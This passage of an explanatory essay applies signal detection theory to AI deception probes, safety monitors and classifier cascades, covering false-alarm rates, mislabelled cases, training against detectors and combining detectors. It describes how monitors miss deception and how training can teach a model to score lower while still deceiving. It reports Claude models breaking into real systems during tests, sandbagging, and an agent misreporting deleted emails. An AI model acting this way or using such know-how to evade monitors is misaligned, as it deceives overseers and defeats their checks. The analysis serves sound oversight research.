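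Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, met the same difficulty when they had language models look for errors in solutions to physics problems. In one condition, the monitor saw a solution one step at a time, and a flag on any step flagged the whole solution. They reported those results separately because false alarms accumulate as solutions get longer.

Recall also accumulates over the steps of a run. In the Qwen3.5-397B runs on SHADE-Arena, the hidden task was under way for about 14 steps on average. If a probe had an independent 26% chance of catching each of those steps, it would catch at least one in almost 99% of the runs. That would make a strict threshold much more useful, but misses are probably not independent either, since a probe that misses one step of a scheme may miss the rest for the same reason. A flag on the tenth step is also little help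 if the agent did the damage on the second. The useful figures are therefore the share of innocent runs flagged and the share of deceptive runs caught before the agent does any harm.

### How many innocent cases a test needs

It takes many innocent cases to show that false alarms are rare. When Mohammadi told the customer-support judge to check every step, it flagged none of 100 fault-free runs, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%.

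By the 3/n rule used earlier for audits, 3,000 innocent cases without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would average three false alarms in a test that size and would have only a 5% chance of raising none. A detector therefore needs a true rate well below 0.1% to pass reliably.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes more cases than setting an upper limit on it. If a test produces k false alarms, the count has a standard deviation of about √k, so the 95% interval is roughly k ± 1.96√k. For the margin to be 20% of the count, 1.96/√k must equal 0.2, which makes k about 96. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, getting that many false alarms takes about 96,000 innocent cases.

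| Margin of error | Measured rate would be | False alarms needed | Innocent cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 0.05% to 0.15% | 15 | 15,000 |
| ±20% | 0.08% to 0.12% | 96 | 96,000 |
| ±10% | 0.09% to 0.11% | 384 | 384,000 |

AgentDecept's 295 negative runs are far too few to measure a low false alarm rate, because a single false alarm would make the rate 0.34%. The SHADE-Arena test of Qwen3.5-397B had 16,896 innocent steps, enough for a margin of error of about 50%. The BashArena test had about 105,000, which would allow a margin of about 20% if the steps were independent.

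These sample sizes are too small when counting steps, because false alarms cluster within runs. Suppose that once one step of a 50-step run has raised a false alarm, each other step in that run has about a 10% chance of raising one too. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. A margin of 20% then requires about 570,000 innocent steps from 11,000 runs. Adding more runs helps more than making each run longer.

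Mislabelled cases are another problem at such low false-alarm rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. If the same share of the cases labelled innocent in a test were really deceptive, even a detector that made no mistakes would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%.

A company with enough ordinary traffic doesn't have to label all of it. It can fix the threshold, apply the probe to 96,000 separate runs and have people check only the runs it flags. If almost all the traffic is innocent and the run-level false-alarm rate is near 0.1%, they will have about a hundred runs to read. As with the audits described earlier, this works only if the reviewers can recognise deception.

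## When moving the threshold cannot deliver the needed recall

Most of the recall figures predicted so far rest on four assumptions: that all bad cases produce the same kind of signal, that scores in use resemble scores in the test, that testers know which cases are bad, and that the model doesn't change in response to the detector. Any of these can be false for detectors of hidden behaviour, and then there may be no threshold that gives an operator enough recall at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

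### A fifth of the cases with no signal

Suppose a probe has a d′ of 3 for 80% of deceptive acts. The other 20% leave no trace in the activations that the probe reads, so they score just like innocent acts and have a d′ of 0. Overall recall is the weighted average for the two groups:

recall = 0.8 × Φ(3 + z(false-alarm rate)) + 0.2 × false-alarm rate.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe catches 75% of the first group and 1% of the second, which makes 60% overall.

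| False-alarm rate | Recall for the mixture | Recall if every case had d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 75% |
| 5% | 74% | 91% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | 99.9% |

To catch 90% of deceptive acts, the operator has to flag half of all innocent ones. At that threshold, the probe catches nearly every deceptive act in the first group, but it catches those in the second only by chance. For 95% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be 75%.

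This cannot be detected from a single operating point. An analyst who knew only that the probe catches 60% at a 1% false-alarm rate would calculate a d′ of 2.6 and predict 90% recall at just under 10% false alarms. The true recall at that false-alarm rate is 78%.

The expected-cost rule can also lead to flagging every act, which makes the probe useless. Even the lowest scores are at least a fifth as common among deceptive acts as among innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.2. If one act in 10,000 is deceptive and a miss is as bad as 50,000 false alarms, the required likelihood ratio is just under 0.2, so every act qualifies. With a d′ of 3 for every case, the same costs would call for a threshold with 98% recall and a 17% false alarm rate.

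The HeyGen images that all three classifiers missed in the Dublin study may have been a group like this. It is not known whether deception by language models contains such groups. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the easiest case for a probe would be a model with some internal feature that is active whenever it deceives. But a pattern in behaviour doesn't need a single internal cause. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing anything that represents one.

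### One general probe or several specialised ones

If different kinds of deception leave different traces, a probe built for one kind should detect it better than a general probe does. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave the model the same factual statement under an honest instruction and a dishonest one, then trained probes to predict from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes couldn't learn whether the statement was true. They trained the general probe with a generic instruction to be deceptive, and 16 specialised probes with instructions for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies.

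They then ran the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers, and the table gives the AUCs for five. MASK is a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, and sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Dataset | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
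| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Searching for a better general probe raised the average only to 0.721.

On MASK's known facts, the general probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged the answer, but a probe for overt lies didn't. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may give truthful answers high deception scores when the model's role calls for a lie.

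The average of 0.797 is optimistic, because they picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results. To check whether they could have chosen the probes in advance, they wrote a new test for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 tests and ranked in the top three in 8. They conclude that the higher average can be achieved if the type of deception is known beforehand. That seems too strong, since knowing the type didn't help in a quarter of the tests, and someone looking for hidden behaviour often won't know the type.

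Even an AUC of 0.797 would be far too low when false alarms must be rare. In the equal-width model, it gives about 12% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 5% for the general probe's average AUC.

When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished honest from deceptive answers in nearly every dataset, even though the general probe's AUC averaged only 0.689.

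### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 306 true facts with honest and deceptive instructions. On held-out facts from the same collection, three of the probes had an AUC of 1.000 and the others had 0.996 and 0.948. On two unfamiliar datasets pooled together, the best of the five had an AUC of 0.722 and the worst had 0.571.

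On the AI Liar dataset, which has 54 examples, four of the five probes scored above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. On Roleplaying, which has 742, none scored above 0.706. The pooled figure mostly reflects Roleplaying because it supplies 93% of the examples.

In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions of an answer are identical, and only the situation in the system prompt makes one of them a lie. In Roleplaying, the situation stays the same and the answer changes. A probe that has learned how a deceptive instruction affects a model may not recognise a false answer. Bajwa and Poesio also point to model size, since a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.964 on Roleplaying.

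An AUC of 0.722 implies about 7% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate if the operator can set the threshold on the new data. An operator who has to reuse a threshold from the old data faces a further problem. The error rates at that threshold depend on where the new scores lie, which the AUC doesn't measure because it depends only on their order. Bajwa and Poesio preferred the AUC to accuracy partly because thresholds aren't comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data.

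The next table starts with a d′ of 3 and a threshold that gives 1% false alarms. Each row then moves some of the scores by one standard deviation.

| What changes | False alarms at the old threshold | Recall at the old threshold | Recall after resetting to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise | 9% | 95% | 75% |
| Only innocent scores rise | 9% | 75% | 37% |
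| Only deceptive scores fall | 1% | 37% | 37% |

If nearly all the traffic is innocent, an operator will notice when nine times as many flags arrive. But the number of flags is almost the same whether all scores have risen or only the innocent ones. Raising the threshold fully solves the problem in the first case but halves recall in the second. When only the deceptive scores fall, the number of flags hardly changes, so the operator loses half the recall without warning. Image detectors have the same weakness when fakes come from a new generator, but their testers can at least make more fakes and check recall on them.

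### What counts as deception

Testers can make an image they know is fake, but they can't be as sure that they have made a deceptive model. Smith and colleagues want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. To label an example, a tester has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be following a learned reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Role-play is a more common difficulty. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI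 safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. A tester who compared this claim with its usual answer would record a lie, though the model may have believed what it had read. In another test, a user said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then said it had done so on purpose, so it was probably not trying to deceive the user.

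These disagreements can affect whole datasets. A probe that flags 80% of role-played lies has 80% recall on them if testers count role-play as deception, and an 80% false-alarm rate if they don't.

FIBS avoids the question of motive by labelling statements that the model should believe are false. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Another option is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A written plan to deceive makes a clear label, but this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write its plan down.

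That could hide the undetectable group in the mixture example. Suppose the probe detects only deception that the model also writes about. Chain-of-thought labels would then count the undetectable fifth of deceptive cases as honest. Because those cases score like honest ones, the measured false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. Measured recall would be 75% instead of the true 60%, with no sign of the error in the results.

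### What a few wrong labels do

Random labelling mistakes have the opposite effect and make a good detector look bad. Suppose a share e of the cases labelled honest are really deceptive, and the same share of the cases labelled deceptive are really honest. Then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − e) × true false-alarm rate + e × true recall.

Measured recall follows the same formula with the two true rates swapped. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a probe with 75% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a measured false-alarm rate of 0.97% + 2.25%, or 3.2%. Its measured recall falls only to 73%.

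| Wrong labels | Measured recall | Measured false-alarm rate | True recall after raising the threshold until measured false alarms are 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 1% | 74% | 1.7% | 63% |
| 3% | 73% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 5% | 71% | 4.7% | 20% |

The last column, which assumes a d′ of 3, shows how much recall a tester can lose by trusting the labels. To get a measured false-alarm rate of 1%, the tester has to raise the threshold until the probe misses most of the deceptive cases wrongly labelled honest, and it then misses most of the other deceptive cases too. With 3% wrong labels, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold is only about 0.03%, so the tester has given up more than half the recall to remove apparent false alarms that were mostly correct flags. Having someone reread the highest-scoring "honest" cases is a much better fix, provided that the reader can recognise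 deception.

### Training against the detector

Developers may use a detector's results to decide how to train a language model or which version to keep, so the detector can change the model it is used on, whereas a radiologist's reading of an X-ray doesn't change the patient's lungs.

Selection alone can weaken a detector. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate versions of a model, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe with a d′ of 3 that gives each version one stable score. The developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest versions and discards every version above it, which removes 75 deceptive versions and 9 honest ones. This helps, because only 25 of the remaining 916 are deceptive, but those 25 are the deceptive versions that the probe scores lowest. If the developer resets the threshold to flag 1% of the remaining honest versions, the probe will catch only 31% of the remaining deceptive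 ones.

Training can do the same thing gradually. If training penalises high scores, it favours any change that lowers them. The model may become more honest or keep deceiving in ways that score lower, and the score can't show which. Neither outcome requires the model to plan. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to assess loan applications. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned the bias without setting off the monitor. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a learned reflex than deliberate concealment.

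They also mention training as a possible use of deception detectors, and a developer might reasonably accept a weaker detector in return for a more honest model. The developer would then need a second detector, not used in training or selection, to check whether the model had become more honest. If both detectors rely on the same signal, the second won't help much.

The same doubt applies to benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks companies report. Cotra also believes there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

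### Would Anthropic's methods reveal a higher risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that the company's models have harmful aims it didn't intend. It rates this risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous edition, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The rating is based partly on the claim that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour but is still undiscovered. Anthropic supports that claim partly with its own alignment assessment.

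METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

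Nobody knows the recall of those methods, so an auditor can't tell how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is misaligned and runs a test with a 1% false alarm rate. A clean result lowers the suspicion to 0.6% if the test has 95% recall, to 2.7% if it has 75%, and only to 8% if it has 20%.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples found only in the internal version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic lists some related limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

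An episode from the same summer shows how a monitor's misses are discovered. A configuration mistake had connected Claude models to the open internet during some cybersecurity tests, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across this set in August while gathering material for METR.

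Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but finding four out of four known incidents is compatible with a true recall as low as 51%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident. A hidden aim may also be harder to search for than internet access, which leaves web addresses in a transcript.

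### Diagnosis without prediction

Because so many assumptions can fail, the rates that signal detection theory predicts for hidden behaviour deserve little trust. A d′ measured on familiar data is almost no guide to recall on a kind of deception that nobody has tested. But the theory can still help an operator work out what has gone wrong, and much of that work doesn't require assuming that scores follow bell curves.

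Suppose a monitor suddenly flags three times as many runs. If the monitored model hasn't changed, the operator can rescore a fixed set of old runs. If their scores are the same as before, the detector still works as it did and the new runs are different. If the company has just updated the model, the operator can have the new version repeat a set of planted deceptive tasks. Lower scores on those tasks, with no change on innocent ones, mean that recall has fallen and resetting the threshold will recover only part of the loss.

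A comparison with random flagging can reveal a group of cases that the detector can't identify. In the mixture example, lowering the threshold until false alarms rise from 10% to 50% increases recall from 79% to 90%. Flagging the passed cases at random, to the same false-alarm rate, would increase it to 88%. When the two results are that close, the score is almost no help in finding the remaining cases, and the operator needs a different source of evidence.

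All these checks except rescoring old runs require deceptive cases that someone has identified by other means. Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers lacked examples of strategic deception that they could label with confidence. They were more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words, as when it reports deleting emails that are still in the inbox. The tester still has to work out whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or had lost track of what it had done.

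## Combining detectors with opposite weaknesses

If no threshold gives a detector enough recall at a tolerable false-alarm rate, its operator can add a second detector. The Dublin results suggest that pairing forensic tools with AI classifiers might help, because the forensic tools caught most of the fakes and the classifiers labeled most of the real images as real. The gain depends on the rule that combines their verdicts and on how often both make the same mistake.

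### Either, both or added evidence

Forensically caught 83% of fakes with a false alarm rate of 30%, and FaceOnLive caught 70% with a rate of 8%. Suppose their errors are independent, so that if one tool misses a fake, the other is no more likely to miss it than any other fake, and the same goes for false alarms. Rettinger and colleagues tested the two tools on different images, so this example illustrates the rules but doesn't predict how the pair would perform.

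The most lenient rule flags an image if either tool flags it. It misses a fake only if both tools miss it, which happens for 0.17 × 0.30, or 5%, of fakes, so recall is 95%. It passes a real image only if both tools pass it, which happens for 0.70 × 0.92, or 64%, of real images, so the false-alarm rate is 36%. A stricter rule flags an image only if both tools flag it. Recall is then 0.83 × 0.70, or 58%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.30 × 0.08, or 2.4%.

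The "either" rule raises recall and the false-positive rate, and the "both" rule lowers them, much as moving a threshold does. The fair comparison is therefore with FaceOnLive alone at a new threshold, where the equal-width model can predict its rates. The last column of the table is for a rule that adds the two tools' evidence.

| Rule | False alarms | Recall | FaceOnLive alone, same false alarms | Added scores, same false alarms |
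|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 36% | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Both | 2.4% | 58% | 48% | 67% |

The "either" rule catches only one more fake in a hundred than FaceOnLive alone, which is little benefit for all the forensic work. The "both" rule gains ten percentage points.

When two pieces of evidence are independent, we can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios or, equivalently, adding the logarithms of those ratios. A flag from Forensically is 2.8 times as common among fakes as among real images, and a flag from FaceOnLive is 8.8 times as common. Each detector can either flag or pass an image, so multiplying their ratios gives four possible results.

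| | Share of fakes | Share of real images | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools flag | 58.1% | 2.4% | 24 | 3.2 |
| Only FaceOnLive flags | 11.9% | 5.6% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Only Forensically flags | 24.9% | 27.6% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Neither flags | 5.1% | 64.4% | 0.08 | −2.5 |

Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, an operator flags the top row first and works down. Stopping after one row gives the "both" rule, stopping after two gives FaceOnLive alone, and stopping after three gives the "either" rule. If the operator has only the detectors' verdicts, adding up their evidence can't beat the best of these options. In the table, the share of images flagged only by Forensically is slightly higher for real images than for fakes, so "either" makes sense only if fakes are common or missing one is worse than a false alarm.

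Scores carry more information than verdicts. FaceOnLive already reports a percentage, and an analyst using Forensically could rate how suspicious each image looks. In the equal-width model, adding the log likelihood ratios amounts to multiplying each score by its own d′ and adding the results. The totals for fakes then average d₁² + d₂² higher than the totals for real images, with a standard deviation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives

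**combined d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(1.48² + 1.93²) = 2.43.**

This beats both verdict rules because it uses how high each tool scores an image. Two moderately high scores can add up to a flag, and one very high score can outweigh a score slightly below the other tool's threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson rule, no other way of combining the two scores does better. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies that rule to blocking unsafe actions by AI agents.

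### Which tool should go first

Rettinger and colleagues advise investigators to screen images with an automated classifier and then examine the flagged ones forensically. This is a "both" rule, because an image counts as fake only if both checks flag it. Recall therefore can't exceed the classifier's 70%, and it would be 58% with Forensically as the second check.

Reversing the order takes far more time but gives the same final verdicts as long as the classifier's result doesn't sway the analyst. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 images, 100 of them fake. FaceOnLive averaged 2.7 seconds per image. The study gives the time for forensic analysis only as minutes, so the table uses an assumed five minutes per image.

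| | Forensic analyses | Total time | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceOnLive, then Forensically on flagged images | 142 | 13 hours | 58 | 22 |
| Forensically, then FaceOnLive on flagged images | 1,000 | 84 hours | 58 | 22 |
| FaceOnLive, then Forensically on passed images | 858 | 72 hours | 95 | 320 |
| Investigator by eye | 0 | 12 hours | 94 | 60 |

Screening with the classifier first is the right order for a "both" rule. The rule suits an investigator who mainly wants to avoid calling a genuine photograph fake, because precision rises from 49% with FaceOnLive alone to 73%. It is unsuited to searching for fakes because it misses 42 of them, 30 of which never reach the analyst. Any HeyGen images would probably be among those 30.

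Looking at every image by eye would take about as long as the recommended procedure and catch 36 more fakes, but also raise 38 more false alarms. Although those figures come from one skilled person and a different set of images from the one used to test Forensically, they are a good reason to try looking by eye before using a forensic tool.

An investigator who keeps the recommended order could at least lower the classifier's threshold. The model predicts that if FaceOnLive flagged 30% of real images, it would catch 92% of fakes, and the pair would catch 76% with 9% false alarms. But using the pair takes about 30 hours of forensic analysis, and FaceOnLive alone would catch a predicted 72% at the same false-alarm rate. A lower threshold might also still miss the HeyGen images, which FaceOnLive gave an average score of 5%.

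### When both detectors miss the same cases

Independence is a generous assumption, because a small or blurred image can be hard for every detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the overlap. If two detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

For Forensically and FaceOnLive, the square root is 0.172, so a correlation of 0.4 raises the share of fakes that both miss from 5% to 12%. The same formula applies to false alarms. The next table gives recall when misses and false alarms are equally correlated, and compares each rule with FaceOnLive alone at the same false-alarm rate.

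| Correlation | "Either" | FaceOnLive alone | "Both" | FaceOnLive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 94% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 93% | 62% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 92% | 65% | 68% |

A correlation of only 0.2 removes nearly all the benefit of either rule. The "both" rule's recall rises with the correlation, but its false-alarm rate triples, from 2.4% to 7.4%. Adding the two tools' scores preserves more of the benefit. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 among fakes and among real images, the best weighted sum still has a d′ of 2.1, compared with FaceOnLive's 1.9.

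In practice, detectors miss many of the same fakes. Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench, the collection that had circulated online, were each called real by at least 18 of the 24 detectors. If the detectors had missed fakes independently at their measured rates, that figure would have been about 11%. All eight general-purpose models missed the same 89 of the 600 fakes, whereas we would expect one or two if their misses were independent.

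Detectors that work in different ways share fewer misses. B-Free, a visual detector, caught 79 (33%) of the 240 fakes that Gemini-3.8-Flash missed. This is close to the 36% it caught overall and implies a correlation of only 0.06 between the two detectors. Flagging an image if either detector does would raise recall from Gemini's 60% to 73%, and raise false alarms from 1.6% to between 3.1% and 4.7%. The equal-width model predicts that Gemini alone could catch 71% to 77% at those false-alarm rates if it had a lower threshold. But Gemini gave only a verdict, so there was no threshold to lower, and adding B-Free is a workable substitute for lowering it.

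Yu and colleagues applied the "either" rule, which flags an item if either detector flags it, to all 80 pairs of a visual detector and a general-purpose model. Compared with the general-purpose model alone, the median pair had 9.4 points more recall and a false-alarm rate 9.0 points higher. The average of recall and specificity improved in only 35 pairs.

A weak partner also adds little to a strong detector. In the Dublin study, the investigator and FaceOnLive judged the same 150 images. The investigator caught 85 of the 90 fakes and flagged 4 of the 60 real images. The published agreement rates imply that adding FaceOnLive under an "either" rule would have caught two to five more fakes and flagged two to five more real images. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found a similar pattern among 24 language models looking for deliberate flaws in code: the better the models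 in a panel, the less the panel improved on its best member.

One advantage of overlap under the "either" rule is that shared false alarms count only once. Two detectors that each flag 1% of innocent cases will together flag between 1% and 2%. An operator with a firm 1% limit therefore has to set stricter thresholds for both or measure the pair directly. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a two-part monitor for failures during operation, sets each part's threshold separately and then measures the combined false-alarm rate on held-out data.

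### Cheap screening before an expensive check

AI companies combine safety classifiers partly to save computation. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little computation scores all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a second stage that uses more. In the simplest design, the first stage doesn't block anything by itself, so it can have a much lower threshold than a classifier working alone.

That low threshold matters because the second stage can't catch a harmful case that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage has a d′ of 3 and escalates 1% of innocent traffic, the cascade can catch at most 75% of harmful cases. Escalating 10% of innocent traffic raises that limit to 96%.

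*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed such a cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for requests and another for responses. The researchers replaced both with one that reads the response together with the request, which improved detection but required 50% more computation.

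They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. They set the larger classifier's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

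If the second stage of a cascade uses 1 unit of compute per case and the first uses a third of a unit, escalating 10% of cases brings the average to 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units per case. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Overall, compute use fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three, and the cascade itself for a factor of about 1.8.

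The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so the final version replaces it with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The probe needs almost no extra compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. By the same arithmetic, compute falls from 0.43 to 0.055 units, or about eightfold, which matches the reduction the researchers found.

| | Computing cost, relative to the previous system | Production traffic refused |
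|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

For an escalated exchange, the final version adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's and refuses if the sum exceeds a second threshold. A logit is a log likelihood ratio plus a constant, so the sum weights and combines the evidence from the two detectors. Unlike a rule that requires both detectors to flag an exchange, this method can refuse one that the classifier alone would have passed if the probe's signal is strong enough.

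Combining the probe with the larger classifier works well because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also let through fewer harmful responses than pairing it with the smaller classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that comparison on the same data they used to test it, which inflates the results, but they found that equal weights did almost as well.

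Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported, but their own version of the previous system refused only 0.073%. The two-stage cascade refused less than the final version. These rates also include correct refusals. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with five in 569,000 on the two-stage cascade. One success is too few to show that the final version misses less, though it clearly needs much less compute.

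### A cascade with two thresholds on one score

In Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the score of their probe for cyberattack requests. The system passes requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) supports this design in theory. When a classifier may leave some cases undecided, the best rule sets two thresholds on the likelihood ratio and leaves the cases between them undecided. A second opinion is most valuable for these cases because a little more evidence can change the decision.

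The probe and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different weaknesses when used alone.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short, harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
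| Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Kramár and colleagues summarised such results in one number, a weighted error in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as the miss rate. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, then by the expected-cost rule this weighting would make one miss about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. False alarms on harmless security questions count for much less, because the researchers consider occasional ones acceptable.

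On this measure, the probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash also gave a lower error than either detector alone, which suggests that Flash corrected many of the probe's borderline mistakes and added fewer of its own.

The cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. They also report the cascade's performance mainly as a weighted error, which doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer misses rather than fewer false alarms. A company that wanted higher recall would need the miss and false-alarm rates separately, along with the share of harmful requests that score below the lower threshold and so never reach Flash.
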